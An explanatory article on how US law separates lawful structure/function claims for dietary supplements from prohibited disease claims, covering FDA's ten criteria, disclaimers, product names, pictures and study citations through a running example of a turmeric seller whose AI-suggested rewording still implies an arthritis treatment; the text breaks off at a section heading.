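# AI rewording of supplement claims that still imply a disease treatment under US rules

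## What US law lets a supplement seller say

Dietary supplements are products taken by mouth to add to the diet, such as vitamins, minerals and herbal extracts. In the United States, a company can usually sell one without first showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it works. The law is stricter about what the company tells buyers. The company may make a structure/function claim, a statement that the product affects or maintains a normal structure or function of the body, such as "calcium builds strong bones" (the example in FDA's *Structure/Function Claims*). It may not make a disease claim, a statement that the product diagnoses, treats, cures, mitigates or prevents a disease. The ban also covers implied disease claims, which convey the same thing through symptoms, a product name, a picture or a cited study, without naming the disease or using the word "treat".

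Suppose a company sells turmeric capsules on a web page with the line "cures arthritis". The owner asks an AI assistant to make the line legal and replaces it with the assistant's suggestion, "supports joint comfort". But the product name still contains part of the word "arthritis", and further down the page a customer still writes that her arthritis has gone. A visitor with arthritis will probably still think the capsules treat it. FDA may conclude the same, in which case the company is selling an unapproved drug.

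### The 1994 Act and FDA's rule of 2000

The distinction comes from the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA). Before DSHEA, according to FDA's *Regulations on Statements Made for Dietary Supplements* (2000), the agency regulated supplements as either foods or drugs, depending on their attributes and the seller's intended uses. If a company claimed an effect on the body unrelated to nutrition, FDA could treat the product as a drug, which the company would have to prove safe and effective before sale. DSHEA lets sellers make certain statements without triggering that requirement. They may describe how a nutrient or dietary ingredient affects the body's structure or function, or the documented mechanism by which it maintains them. They may also make claims of general well-being, and claims about classical deficiency diseases such as scurvy if they disclose how common the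 disease is in the United States.

FDA had to define the line between structure/function claims and disease claims. It proposed a rule in April 1998 and received more than 235,000 submissions, many of them form letters. The vast majority objected to all or part of the proposal, but health professionals and patient groups mostly supported it or wanted it stricter. In August 1999, FDA held a public meeting on three questions, including whether to allow implied disease claims as structure/function claims. The final rule of 6 January 2000, now 21 CFR 101.93, still prohibited implied disease claims, but in response to the comments FDA allowed many individual claims that it had proposed to prohibit.

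FDA also wanted a new definition of disease, but it dropped the idea and kept one from 1993. That definition covers damage to an organ, part, structure or system of the body that keeps it from working properly, as well as a state of health that leads to such a failure. FDA gives cardiovascular disease as an example of the first and hypertension as an example of the second. The definition clearly includes arthritis but excludes diseases caused by nutrient deficiencies.

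FDA's definition of disease does not settle whether a given claim is about a disease, so the agency added ten criteria for judging this. They cover the claim's wording and the product name, pictures and citations around it. FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002), a plain-language version of the rule for small businesses, says that it may not always be possible to draw a clear line and that the answer depends on context. Context here means the information in the product's labelling, which is the label and the written, printed or graphic matter that accompanies the product.

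### Three conditions for a structure/function claim

A seller who stays on the right side of the line still has three things to do.

Before making a claim, the company must have substantiation, meaning evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading. Rewording the claim does not supply that evidence. "Supports joint comfort" is still a factual claim about what the capsules do, and a company with no evidence that turmeric cures arthritis may also have none that it makes joints more comfortable.

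A company must notify FDA no later than 30 days after it first markets a supplement with a structure/function claim. FDA's *Notifications for Structure/Function and Related Claims in Dietary Supplement Labeling* lists what the notice must contain: the company's name and address, the text of the statement, the ingredient, the product's name and brand, and the signature of someone who certifies that the company has substantiation. The list does not require testimonials, photographs or the rest of the company's web page, so FDA can find the statement unobjectionable without having seen what surrounds it.

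The review usually takes up to a month. If FDA objects, it typically sends a "courtesy letter," which the company doesn't have to answer. If it has no objection, it generally sends nothing. FDA warns companies not to treat a letter or the absence of one as a statement about whether the product meets other legal requirements. An owner who notified FDA of the claim "supports joint comfort" and heard nothing back would therefore know very little about whether the page complies with the law.

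Finally, the claim must carry the DSHEA disclaimer in boldface type. The disclaimer consists of a notice that FDA has not evaluated the statement, followed by the sentence "This product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease." Adding it does not make a disease claim permissible, though sellers sometimes act as if it does. FDA lists the disclaimer and the absence of a disease claim as separate requirements, and a company has to meet both. For example, "cures arthritis" is still a disease claim when the disclaimer appears with it.

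### Why a disease claim makes the product a drug

US law defines a drug largely by its intended use, the purpose for which a seller offers the product. Any article intended for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease is a drug. So is any article, other than food, intended to affect the structure or function of the body. On its own, the structure/function part would cover a great many supplements. In 1994 Congress amended that part, but not the disease part, so that a supplement does not become a drug solely because its label carries a proper structure/function claim.

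The same capsule can therefore be a supplement on one website and a drug on another. Officials judge intended use from objective evidence, such as labelling, advertising and what the seller's representatives tell customers, and do not have to prove what the owner privately intended. Once that evidence points to use for arthritis, the capsule is a drug, and in practice almost always a new drug. A company must show FDA that a new drug is safe and effective for its intended use before selling it, which our turmeric seller has not done.

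The restriction on disease claims applies even if the claim is true. If a good trial found that a company's capsules relieved arthritis, the company would have better evidence but still no approval. Many commenters on the 1998 proposal objected that people should be free to receive any health information that is truthful and not misleading. One commenter on the other side replied that no valid data on effectiveness exist for most supplements, so nobody can give "truthful" information about their effects. FDA answered that the restriction comes from the statute, which does not suppress information about disease uses but requires such claims to meet a standard of evidence and go through agency review. The dispute is over whether sellers should check disease claims themselves, with regulators following up afterwards, or FDA should check them beforehand.

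FDA argues for checking disease claims beforehand because people may act on them in harmful ways. They may treat themselves for a serious illness without a diagnosis, take a product that does not work in place of one that does, or feel protected enough to skip a cancer screening. A supplement may also interact with medicines they already take for the disease. FDA gave no figures for these possible harms in that discussion, but its reasoning applies equally to an implied claim if buyers understand it as they would an explicit one.

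A company can lawfully connect a supplement with a disease through a health claim, which links a substance to a reduced risk of disease, as in "calcium may reduce the risk of osteoporosis". According to FDA's *Dietary Supplement Labeling Guide* (2005), FDA must authorise the claim before a company uses it, and significant scientific agreement must support it. When the evidence is weaker, FDA sometimes permits a "qualified" health claim, which must state how strong the evidence is.

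FDA has approved only 12 health claims through the full petition process, according to Mondaq's *Science-Backed But Not FDA-Approved*. In September 2025 the Alliance for Natural Health USA, an advocacy group, and several supplement companies tried a shorter route. They notified FDA of 118 claims based on statements by government scientific bodies, including one that turmeric extracts may reduce the risk of osteoarthritis. FDA refused 114 of them and said the other four were not health claims, according to National Law Review's *Dietary Supplement Companies, Natural Medicine Group Sue FDA Over Health Claims* (2026). The plaintiffs sued in April 2026, arguing that FDA had misread the statute and violated their right to commercial speech. Lee (2026), in *Supplement Makers Say FDA Added Illegal Label Review*, reports that they were still pursuing the case before a federal judge in Washington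 on 13 November. Even a complete win would not let our seller use the original line again, because curing arthritis is a different claim from lowering the risk of osteoarthritis.

### Two agencies and one website

FDA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, both regulate supplement claims. Under a 1971 working agreement, FDA takes the lead on labelling and the FTC on advertising.

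The two agencies also apply different tests. FDA considers whether the seller is offering the product for a disease. The FTC considers whether the advertising is deceptive, based on the net impression the whole advertisement makes on a reasonable consumer, and whether the seller has evidence for what the advertisement conveys. A well-proven disease claim could in principle satisfy the FTC and still make the product an unapproved drug. A claim about joint comfort could be acceptable in form as a structure/function claim but still be deceptive if it is unproven.

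The FTC continued to focus on evidence for health claims in the first half of 2026, according to NutraIngredients' *Mid-year 2026* (2026). In the most prominent case, it sued Amare Global, which sells through a network of individual distributors. The FTC alleges that Amare misrepresented its supplements, which it marketed to adults and children, as able to treat or cure conditions including depression, anxiety and ADHD.

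A seller's website normally falls under both the FTC and FDA. The FTC can treat it as advertising because it promotes the product. It can also be labelling. In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that leaflets can "accompany" a product shipped separately if they explain it and form part of the same effort to sell it. FDA often applies that reasoning to a page where customers read about a supplement and order it. Even if a page is not labelling, FDA can use it as evidence of the product's intended use. Keeping disease claims off the turmeric bottle therefore does not help a seller who leaves the arthritis testimonial online.

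### The disclaimer since December 2025

Of the rules on the DSHEA disclaimer, only those on placement are in flux. The regulation lets a company print the disclaimer next to the claim or link the two with a symbol such as an asterisk. It also requires the disclaimer on each label panel that carries a claim. Many companies print the claim and an asterisk on the front and the disclaimer only on the side or back.

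In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), dated 11 December, FDA said it was likely to propose dropping the "each panel" requirement unless its review turned up significant concerns. It cited label clutter and unnecessary cost, and acknowledged that it had rarely, if ever, enforced the requirement. FDA does not intend to enforce the requirement before it issues a new rule. Companies must still put the disclaimer on the label and link it to every structure/function claim. FDA limited this relief to product label panels and did not mention websites.

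Supplement makers still face private lawsuits over disclaimer placement, which FDA's forbearance does not automatically stop. Their leading trade association, the Council for Responsible Nutrition (2026), therefore petitioned FDA on 6 May 2026 for a direct final rule, a fast procedure that skips the usual round of proposal and comment. It asked FDA to accept one boxed disclaimer on one panel, with an asterisk at each claim, and to declare that the change applies retroactively and overrides private suits. In pamphlets and catalogues, the disclaimer would still have to appear on the same page as the claim, because readers may not turn back to look for it.

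The Council argues that this was always the correct reading of the regulation. It contends that a disclaimer can "appear" on a panel through an asterisk, and cites a 2024 appeals court decision that an asterisk puts consumers on notice of qualifications. FDA's letter does not fit this argument well, because the agency wrote of a requirement that it does not enforce, not of the absence of a requirement. The Council also acknowledges in a footnote that FDA's 1997 explanation of the rule referred to keeping the claim and disclaimer in the "same field of vision".

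FDA does not appear to have proposed or finalised a disclaimer rule by late November 2026. National Law Review's *2026 Regulatory Agenda Released* (2026) highlights planned FDA rules from the July federal agenda, and none is a disclaimer rule. On 17 November, FDA proposed a supplement rule, but it concerns whether companies may sell the ingredient N-acetyl-L-cysteine in supplements (National Law Review, *FDA Proposes Rule to Permit NAC in Dietary Supplements*, 2026). Neither the letter nor the petition would change the definition of a disease claim.

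### How readers get more than the words state

A sentence can imply a claim because people routinely understand more than it literally states. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account in "Logic and Conversation", a 1967 lecture published in 1975, and called the extra meaning conversational implicature. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating by telling the truth, giving enough information, keeping to the point and being reasonably clear. When the literal words seem to fall short of that, listeners work out what the speaker must have meant.

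Grice's best-known example is a letter of reference for a philosophy post. The teacher writes only that the candidate's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher knows the candidate's work and what the reader needs to know, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks he is no good at philosophy but would rather not write it down.

A visitor to the turmeric page can reason in the same way. The seller chose to show her a customer whose arthritis has gone, which would be irrelevant unless the capsules had something to do with it. She then reads the line about joint comfort as a mild description of the same benefit and concludes that the seller is offering something for arthritis. Most people do this without noticing the steps. FDA relies on the same ability when it warns that a statement can describe a disease's symptoms without naming the disease, so that the intended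 use "may be inferred".

Grice held that most implicatures attach to the content of a remark and not to its exact phrasing, so a paraphrase with the same content, in the same setting, tends to carry the same implicature. "Supports joint comfort" differs in content from "cures arthritis", so replacing the second with the first removes the explicit promise of a cure. It does not change what visitors infer from the name and the testimonial.

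He also held that a speaker can cancel an implicature by denying it. The teacher, for example, could have added that he did not mean to cast doubt on the candidate's philosophy. The DSHEA disclaimer is worded like such a denial. But a denial cancels an inference only if the reader believes the writer means it, and the law requires this same fixed text beside every structure/function claim.

Grice was explaining what speakers mean, but the law applies different tests. FDA looks at objective evidence of intended use, and the FTC looks at how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim. An owner who sincerely believed that the new sentence had fixed the page could therefore still be making an implied disease claim.

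## When the wording itself implies a disease

Almost every disease disturbs some structure or function of the body, so a seller can usually describe a treatment by its effect on the body without naming the disease. "Prevents bone fragility in post-menopausal women" doesn't name osteoporosis, but it describes preventing it. In the preamble to its 2000 rule, FDA concluded that Congress had allowed structure/function claims only when they are not also disease claims. The agency therefore identifies disease claims first, and the remaining claims may qualify as structure/function claims.

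A statement is a disease claim if it meets any one of the rule's ten criteria. Nine deal with the wording, and the other deals mainly with what surrounds it.

### Diseases, named or described

A statement meets the first criterion if it claims an effect on a specific disease or class of diseases. "Reduces the pain and stiffness associated with arthritis" names the disease. FDA's 2002 guide also gives examples that describe a disease without naming it: "relieves crushing chest pain" (angina), "relief of bronchospasm" (asthma) and "improves joint mobility and reduces inflammation" (rheumatoid arthritis). The 1998 proposal lists "helps promote urinary tract health" and "promotes relaxation" as claims that don't meet the criterion. FDA reasoned that these phrases refer broadly to body systems or functions, without enough mention of specific abnormalities or symptoms to suggest a particular disease.

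Many commenters wanted sellers to be free to make any truthful claim that did not name a disease. FDA replied that sellers can make most treatment claims, including claims about life-threatening diseases, without naming the disease, and buyers will still easily understand them. It also thought it would be illogical for Congress to forbid companies to make a claim expressly but let them imply it. Some commenters proposed a narrower ban, covering only synonyms for a disease (such as "tumor" for cancer) or its direct manifestations. FDA agreed that these are disease claims but said that a ban limited to them would miss other phrases consumers clearly understand, such as "Herbal Prozac", which refers to the antidepressant.

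### Signs and symptoms

The second criterion covers claims about the characteristic signs or symptoms of a disease, in scientific or lay terms. In 1998, FDA proposed to ask whether health professionals or consumers would recognise a symptom as characteristic of a disease. Companies asked how many people had to recognise it and whether companies would have to run surveys. One commenter complained that FDA could prohibit an explanation of why buyers should take a supplement as soon as they learned it.

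FDA dropped the recognition test in 2000. It now asks whether the condition is a disease and whether the signs or symptoms in the claim are characteristic of it, which a company can check in medical textbooks. Mentioning one characteristic symptom can be enough to imply the disease.

The new test is easier to apply but depends less on what buyers understand, so a phrase can imply a disease in law even if many buyers would miss the implication. For example, "inhibits platelet aggregation" means stopping blood cells called platelets from clumping together. FDA listed the phrase as acceptable in its 1998 proposal, and one commenter said it means nothing to most consumers. But in the final rule FDA called it a disease claim, because doctors inhibit platelets to prevent strokes and repeat heart attacks.

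FDA had more trouble with cholesterol claims. In 1998 it proposed to prohibit "lowers cholesterol" but allow "helps maintain a healthy cholesterol level". A trade association asked how a healthy cholesterol level differs from a lower one. Others said both phrases are about preventing heart disease and that changing the words does not change what the product does.

FDA kept the distinction between maintaining and lowering cholesterol but narrowed the wording it accepts. It reasoned that a normal cholesterol level is not a sign of disease and that the body needs cholesterol for cell membranes, hormones and bile. It accepted the phrase "helps to maintain cholesterol levels that are already within the normal range". It dropped "healthy" partly because people also use "healthy cholesterol" to mean HDL, one type of cholesterol. "Lowers cholesterol" remains a disease claim however the seller qualifies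 it, and even the accepted phrase becomes one if the labelling as a whole implies that the product lowers high cholesterol.

In 1998, FDA proposed to treat "reduces joint pain" as a disease claim. Commenters objected that joints can also hurt after too much exercise, and one argued that the phrase should be acceptable if the rest of the labelling was clearly about something other than arthritis. FDA maintained that joint pain is characteristic of arthritis, citing the Merck Manual, a medical reference work, which describes joint tenderness as the most sensitive physical sign of rheumatoid arthritis. But it allowed "helps support cartilage and joint function" because that claim is about maintaining normal function rather than treating pain.

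A company that rewords a claim about pain as one about function also changes what it has to prove. Some commenters complained that companies cannot test maintenance claims properly. They said a trial can count infections but cannot show that cranberry extract "supports healthy urinary tract functioning". FDA agreed that some permitted claims are hard to substantiate but did not accept this as a reason to allow disease claims. For example, it said a company could test "supports mood" by measuring changes in mood that fall short of clinical depression. By the same reasoning, a trial that measured pain in arthritis patients may not be good evidence that a supplement supports normal joint function.

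### Ageing, menopause and other natural states

Ageing, pregnancy, menopause and the menstrual cycle are not diseases, but some of the conditions that come with them are. FDA's 1998 proposal would have treated such a condition as a disease if consumers or health professionals could recognise it as abnormal. Hot flashes, premenstrual syndrome and the decline of sexual function with age would all have counted. Most commenters objected that these are too common to be diseases.

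In the final rule, FDA limited the criterion to abnormal conditions that are uncommon or can cause significant or permanent harm. It ordinarily treats a condition as common if more than half of the people going through that stage of life have it. Sellers may therefore make structure/function claims about hot flashes, morning sickness, wrinkles and mild memory problems in old age, but not about osteoporosis, glaucoma or Alzheimer's disease. They may also make such claims about ordinary acne, but not about cystic acne, which can leave severe scars.

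A common condition can still count as a disease. Some commenters wanted to treat anything that affects more than half the population as normal, including benign prostatic hypertrophy, an enlarged prostate that can obstruct urine flow. FDA refused, saying the condition is not a consequence of ageing and that men can suffer lasting harm without effective treatment.

A claim that sounds like ordinary maintenance can become a disease claim because of the people it is addressed to. FDA rejected "helps to maintain normal urine flow in men over 50 years old". Urine flow normally declines in that group, mostly because of enlarged prostates, so a product that "maintained" it would be improving it. FDA also rejected "maintain normal bone density in post-menopausal women", because women characteristically develop osteoporosis after menopause.

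### Drugs, treatments and infection

Sellers can also imply a disease by referring to its treatment. Calling a supplement an antibiotic, an antidepressant or a vaccine places it in a class of products that people strongly connect with disease. The 1998 proposal contrasted such names with "energizer" and "adaptogen", a term herbal sellers use for products that supposedly help the body cope with stress. Whether some class names imply a disease depends on the words around them. For example, a company may sell a "diuretic that relieves temporary water-weight gain" because FDA considers the added words to rule out a disease use.

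"Anti-inflammatory", a word that often appears in turmeric advertising, is less settled. In 2000 FDA said that claiming an anti-inflammatory effect on the digestive tract would be a disease claim, because people strongly associate the term with treating certain serious digestive diseases. Two years later, FDA said that a company could call a supplement an anti-inflammatory if the context made clear that it was intended to affect structure or function, not disease. A seller who puts the word beside a line about sore joints is unlikely to qualify for that exception.

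Another criterion covers claims that a product is a substitute for a treatment, such as FDA's example "Herbal Prozac". A claim that a supplement has fewer side effects than a drug for a disease also counts, because it implies that both have the same purpose. FDA contrasted these claims with "use as part of your weight loss plan", which identifies no drug or therapy. Several medical associations objected that this phrase implies treatment of obesity. FDA agreed that obesity is a disease but said that being overweight is not, and that both overweight and obese people follow weight-loss plans.

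A seller also makes a disease claim by saying that a supplement adds to the effect of a treatment. FDA's example told buyers to use the product "when taking insulin" to help maintain a healthy blood sugar level. When a commenter asked whether removing those three words would make the statement acceptable, FDA said it would, because people who take insulin have diabetes and the shorter sentence no longer refers to them. In this case, a small edit changes the claim's legal category even though the product stays the same.

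Under the criterion on side effects, "Helps maintain intestinal flora" is acceptable, but claiming to do the same for people on antibiotics is a disease claim. Antibiotics can suppress protective gut bacteria and let harmful ones overgrow, so FDA reads the longer claim as a promise to prevent that overgrowth. The 1998 proposal had drawn complaints that FDA was classifying adverse reactions as diseases. In response, FDA stated in the final rule that the criterion applies only if the side effect is itself a disease. A company may claim, for instance, that its supplement makes up for a nutrient that a drug depletes.

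The criterion on the body's response to disease produced the finest distinction. "Supports the immune system" is a structure/function claim, but "supports the body's antiviral capabilities" is a disease claim. Commenters on both sides saw no significant difference. Some wanted both phrases allowed, and others thought that even the general one could suggest a treatment for HIV. FDA replied that the second phrase is more specific, because the immune system has other functions, such as disposing of old red blood cells, whereas antiviral capabilities relate only to viral diseases. The physiology is accurate, but few people are likely to buy an immune supplement for its effect on old red blood cells. The distinction gives companies a usable rule, but it doesn't show that buyers understand the two phrases differently.

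The last criterion covers any statement that "otherwise suggests" an effect on a disease. Commenters called it a catch-all that would let FDA prohibit anything. FDA answered that it would still have to show that a statement implied an effect on disease, and it allowed two examples that commenters feared it would prohibit. One was the claim that ginger supports the cardiovascular system by inhibiting the synthesis of two substances "associated with platelet aggregation". Allowing that claim is hard to reconcile with FDA's ruling, in the same document, that "inhibits platelet aggregation" is a disease claim.

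### Why a list of banned words cannot decide

One commenter proposed a much simpler system. Sellers would avoid "diagnose", "prevent", "treat", "cure" and "mitigate", but could use "stimulate", "maintain", "support", "regulate", "promote" and similar words. FDA rejected this because a seller could still refer to a specific disease, even explicitly, by avoiding the five banned verbs. For example, "relieves arthritis pain" and "for cancer" would both pass.

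The presidential commission that advised on supplement labels relied more on specific words than FDA does. According to FDA, it advised against drug-related terms such as "treat" and "cure", and accepted "support" and "maintain" only where the statement did not suggest disease prevention or treatment. FDA's 2002 guide applies that condition to both groups of words. "Support", "maintain", "restore" and "promote" can create a disease claim in context, and "prevent", "cure" and "treat" do so if the context implies an effect on a disease. The pairs below, all from FDA's documents, show how little the choice of verb affects whether a statement is a disease claim.

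| Verb | Structure/function claim | Disease claim |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain | "maintains healthy lung function" | "maintains healthy lungs in smokers" |
| Promote | "helps promote digestion" | "promotes low blood pressure" |
| Improve | "improves absentmindedness" | "improves joint mobility and reduces inflammation" |
| Relieve | "relief of sour stomach" | "relieves crushing chest pain" |
| Prevent | prevention and treatment of motion sickness | "prevents irregular heartbeat" |

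A word list would therefore wrongly pass the claim about smokers' lungs, which contains only approved-sounding words, and wrongly reject the claim about motion sickness, which FDA allows even though it uses both "prevention" and "treatment".

Banning disease names would work better, but it would still miss every claim that relies on symptoms. Even the word "disease" is acceptable in some sentences. FDA allows "a good diet promotes good health and prevents the onset of disease", but if the seller deletes "a good diet", the rest becomes a disease claim because it then refers to the product. To catch that, a person or program has to work out what the sentence is about. A list can still find obvious problems such as "cures arthritis", but a clean result doesn't prove that the claim is legal.

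### Is the line too unclear?

Medical and consumer groups said that FDA's criteria for implied disease claims were too vague to protect the public and that many maintenance claims imply disease prevention. Industry commenters said that a ban on implied claims gave FDA "unlimited discretion". Others argued that nobody could draw a principled distinction between implied disease claims and permitted ones.

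FDA agreed that clear lines between permitted claims and disease claims may be very difficult to draw, a point its 2002 guide later repeated. It also acknowledged that some permitted claims may imply disease prevention to some consumers. It argued that Congress had built the law on this distinction, so the agency had to draw the line somewhere. FDA declined to require market research on how consumers understand claims, saying this would be impractical for every possible claim, and relied on its own experience in interpreting them.

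The critics' best evidence is how often FDA changed its answers. Between April 1998 and January 2000, it moved "inhibits platelet aggregation" from acceptable to prohibited and did the reverse for claims about hot flashes. It first treated "alleviates constipation" as a disease claim, then allowed relief of "occasional constipation". An earlier FDA letter had accepted "lowers cholesterol" if the claim mentioned a healthy diet. If FDA's specialists could reclassify these phrases in under two years, a small company could reasonably have been unsure about them.

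Close cases may still be a minority. By the time of the proposal, companies had sent FDA about 2,300 notifications of claims, and FDA had objected to roughly 150. Some commenters took this as a sign that there was little confusion. FDA replied that not objecting to a claim did not mean accepting it, and that many companies had apparently never notified it of their claims, so we can't tell from these figures how many claims were lawful. But FDA also judged that most of the claims in the notifications were consistent with the final rule, which suggests that the criteria work for many ordinary phrases.

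### Three borderline phrases

FDA allows the claim "for the relief of occasional sleeplessness" because occasional sleeplessness is not characteristic of a disease. "Helps you fall asleep if you have difficulty falling asleep" implies insomnia, so it is a disease claim unless the context makes clear that the product is only for occasional use. FDA likewise allows claims about occasional heartburn but not recurrent or persistent heartburn. Adding "occasional" helps only when healthy people also have the symptom now and then, so a claim about occasional crushing chest pain would still imply a disease.

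"Improves absentmindedness" drew more opposition. A member of the presidential commission considered it a disease claim because people associate absentmindedness with Alzheimer's disease. FDA disagreed, saying that absentmindedness is less serious than the memory loss characteristic of Alzheimer's and that most absentminded people have no disease. That describes the symptom reasonably well but leaves open how someone worried about early dementia would read the label. FDA therefore accepts the phrase only if nothing in the context links it to a disease.

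In 2000, FDA did not rule on whether a claim to relieve joint discomfort after exercise implies a disease, and its reasoning supports both answers. In the seller's favour, FDA accepted claims about muscle pain after exercise because that pain does not come from a disease, and it said that context can count for a claim as well as against it. But FDA treats joint pain as characteristic of arthritis, and "discomfort" may be only a milder everyday word for pain. It also allows claims about minor pain only when they do not mention a part of the body that would imply a disease.

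The phrase is probably defensible on a page clearly about recovery from sport. It is much harder to defend on a page for older people with stiff hands, where "after exercise" would do little to stop readers from thinking of arthritis. "Supports joint function" is safer because FDA has accepted nearly the same claim, but it too can become a disease claim if the rest of the page points to arthritis.

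## When names, pictures, studies and testimonials imply a disease

Under the fourth of FDA's ten criteria, 21 CFR 101.93(g)(2)(iv), a seller can imply an effect on a disease through the product's name, a statement about its ingredients, a cited publication, the word "disease", or "pictures, vignettes, symbols, or other means". Changing "cures arthritis" to "supports joint comfort" on the turmeric page leaves these other elements unchanged.

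### Product names

In its 2002 guide, FDA said a product name should not contain the name of a disease, a recognisable part of one, or a term that suggests treatment or prevention, such as "cure", "treat", "correct" or "prevent". FDA's examples of names that fail are "CarpalHealth", which implies an effect on carpal tunnel syndrome (a nerve condition of the wrist), and "CircuCure", which implies an effect on circulatory disorders. The turmeric product has the same problem as "CarpalHealth" because buyers can recognise "arthritis" in its name, and adding a mild word such as "health" would not change that.

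Other names depend on context. "Soothing Sleep" mentions neither a disease nor treatment, but FDA says it could be a claim to treat insomnia unless the labelling makes clear the product is for something like occasional sleeplessness. FDA does not say that similar labelling would make "CarpalHealth" acceptable.

Some companies hint at a disease less directly. NutraIngredients' *Get cute, get caught* (2017) describes product text that spells a disease's acronym with the first letters of its words, which are capitalised and in a different colour. Other companies put part of a word like "medicine" in a name, or use a rhyme. According to NutraIngredients, the rules do not expressly forbid any of these, but a warning letter to a company that had tried something similar prompted the article. The coloured acronym seems especially hard to defend, because the colour has no purpose unless buyers recognise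 the disease.

The product names in FDA's recent letters are mostly much blunter. In *Meta Labs Pharmaceuticals, LLC* (2026), a warning letter of 15 May, FDA wrote "Name of product is a claim" beside a supplement sold as "Arthritis Bursitis Rheumatism". FDA concluded that this and five other products were unapproved new drugs. It gave the company 15 working days to reply and warned that it could seize the products or seek an injunction. A warning letter states FDA's position and is not a court ruling, and FDA invited the company to explain its reasoning if it disagreed.

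The same letter contains a case closer to the turmeric page. For a product called "Diabetic Advantage", FDA quoted only the label: the name, the line "Supports: Glucose management" and the words "Anti-Inflammatory and Pain". Someone who has just read "Diabetic" will probably take "glucose management" to mean managing diabetes, even though a company might think "supports" makes that line a structure/function claim.

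FDA also sends online advisory letters, which give a seller 30 days to correct its website before the agency adds the company to a public list of products illegally marketed for serious diseases. One, FDA's *Coco March Vita Tienda* (2026), concerns an "Osteoarthritis Kit" and five other kits named after diseases. Another, FDA's *BeyondLifestyle LLC* (2026), concerns products with names such as "Diabetes package" and "Cure everything". In both cases, FDA found that the website recommended or suggested the products for diseases, but the agency did not separate the effect of the names from the effect of the other claims. The letters therefore give little indication of how FDA would treat a subtler name on a page that otherwise avoids disease claims.

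A product name that doesn't mention a disease gives a seller little protection. In FDA's *Pinnacle Health Brands, LLC* (2026), the product was called "Ring Clear", but FDA found that the website suggested it for heart disease, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. "Thyroid Support" sounds even more like a structure/function claim. According to FDA's *Time Challenger Labs International, Inc* (2025), the product's page said it helped support the thyroid "whether you have issues with Hyper or Hypo Thyroid issues". FDA listed that sentence as evidence that the product was a drug. Although the seller used "support" in both the name and the sentence, it offered the product to people with overactive or underactive thyroids.

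### Ingredients known as drugs, and the word "disease"

A seller can also imply a disease by naming an ingredient, even just in the ingredient list, if FDA has regulated it primarily as a drug and consumers know it well for its use, or claimed use, against a disease. FDA's examples are aspirin, the heart medicine digoxin, and laetrile, which promoters have sold as a cancer treatment.

Both conditions have to hold. Many buyers may associate turmeric with arthritis, but it is a common spice and FDA has not regulated it primarily as a drug, so listing it should not count as a disease claim. If FDA approved an ingredient as a drug before anyone marketed it as a supplement, the law excludes it from supplements altogether, regardless of how the claim is worded.

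The fourth criterion also covers the word "disease". FDA allows the word in general statements about prevention, such as its example about a good diet, but not if the statement refers to a specific disease, product or ingredient. The turmeric seller therefore could not replace "a good diet" with "turmeric".

### Pictures and symbols

FDA generally accepts pictures of healthy organs but treats pictures of abnormal organs or tissue as implying a disease. By that standard, a drawing of a healthy knee would be fine on the turmeric page, but an X-ray of a damaged knee would imply arthritis even without a caption.

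FDA is stricter about heart symbols and EKG tracings. It ordinarily treats the heart symbol as an implied disease claim because people so widely recognise it as a sign of disease treatment and prevention. It treats EKG tracings, the lines that show the heart's electrical activity, the same way. This includes healthy tracings, because the average consumer cannot tell them from unhealthy ones.

Harrison (2013), a partner at the law firm Venable, called FDA's position on the heart symbol "absurd", because a company may write "Helps support a healthy heart". He has a point about consistency. A small red heart adds little to those words, and FDA cites no consumer research in its guide showing that buyers read the symbol differently. The EKG rule is better justified, since it rests on something most people cannot do.

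Harrison also considered a picture that a joint supplement might use. He thinks a hand with its joints highlighted in red may be an implied disease claim, because the red could suggest pain or arthritis, while a plain hand probably is not. This is one lawyer's reading and not an FDA decision, but it follows FDA's distinction between healthy and abnormal organs. On this reading, even a small change to a picture may imply a disease, though the designer might add the red only to show which part of the body the product is for.

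Sellers sometimes use the prescription symbol "Rx". FDA does not automatically treat it as a disease claim, because doctors prescribe some drugs for conditions that are not diseases. Using it can still be illegal because buyers may think they are getting a prescription drug without a prescription, which makes the labelling misleading.

### Citing a study of osteoarthritis

Studies are harder to deal with than pictures, because the law requires sellers to have evidence and many reasonably want to show it. Commenters on the 1998 proposal complained that FDA's original criterion would stop companies from giving consumers the information behind their claims. In response, FDA revised the rule. Under the revised version, a publication title that mentions a disease counts as a disease claim only if, in context, it implies that the product can be used against the disease.

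The final test has two parts. The citation must refer to a disease use, and it must imply treatment or prevention of a disease when someone considers the labelling as a whole. The regulation gives three examples of how the second part can happen:

- the citation is on the immediate product label or packaging;
- it is inappropriately prominent (FDA has mentioned highlighting, bold type and large type);
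- it has no proper relationship to the product's express claims.

FDA also describes an acceptable citation. It appears in the bibliography section of the labelling, belongs to a balanced discussion of the scientific literature, is not excessively prominent compared with the other citations, and gives legitimate support to a structure/function claim for the product. FDA lists these features together, so a seller should not assume that one is enough.

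Suppose the turmeric seller cites a trial with the invented title "Turmeric extract for pain in knee osteoarthritis". The title refers to a disease use, which meets the first part of the test. If the seller prints the citation on the bottle, or puts it in bold next to the order button, it very likely implies that the capsules treat osteoarthritis. The citation would be less risky in a reference list at the bottom of the page, among other studies of turmeric and joints, including any that found no benefit.

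Moving the citation doesn't settle whether it supports the new claim. The trial tested pain in people with osteoarthritis, while the new line is about joint comfort and is meant to concern people without a disease. The old claim, "cures arthritis", was illegal, but it was at least about the condition studied. The citation fits the new express claim less well, and a poor fit is one of the three signs of a disease claim in the regulation. An owner who changes only the sentence may therefore make this part of the page worse.

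A product that reduces pain in damaged joints might also make healthy joints more comfortable, but this trial would not show that. A trial in people with no joint disease would support the new claim better and would probably not have a disease in its title. If the seller has no such trial, it would be better to drop the citation and then ask whether there is enough evidence for the claim itself.

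FDA does act on citations of scientific publications. A legal commentary on JD Supra describes a warning letter of 31 March 2020 in which the agency treated a company's citations as labelling. FDA used them, along with the company's websites, Amazon storefront, social media and printed literature, to decide that the products were drugs. Citeline's *Warnings Note Disease Treatment Studies Placed Too Close To Supplements* reports letters to companies that directed customers to studies about preventing or treating diseases. The ingredients included glucosamine, which is common in joint supplements, and curcumin, a compound found in turmeric.

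### A blog post about curcumin

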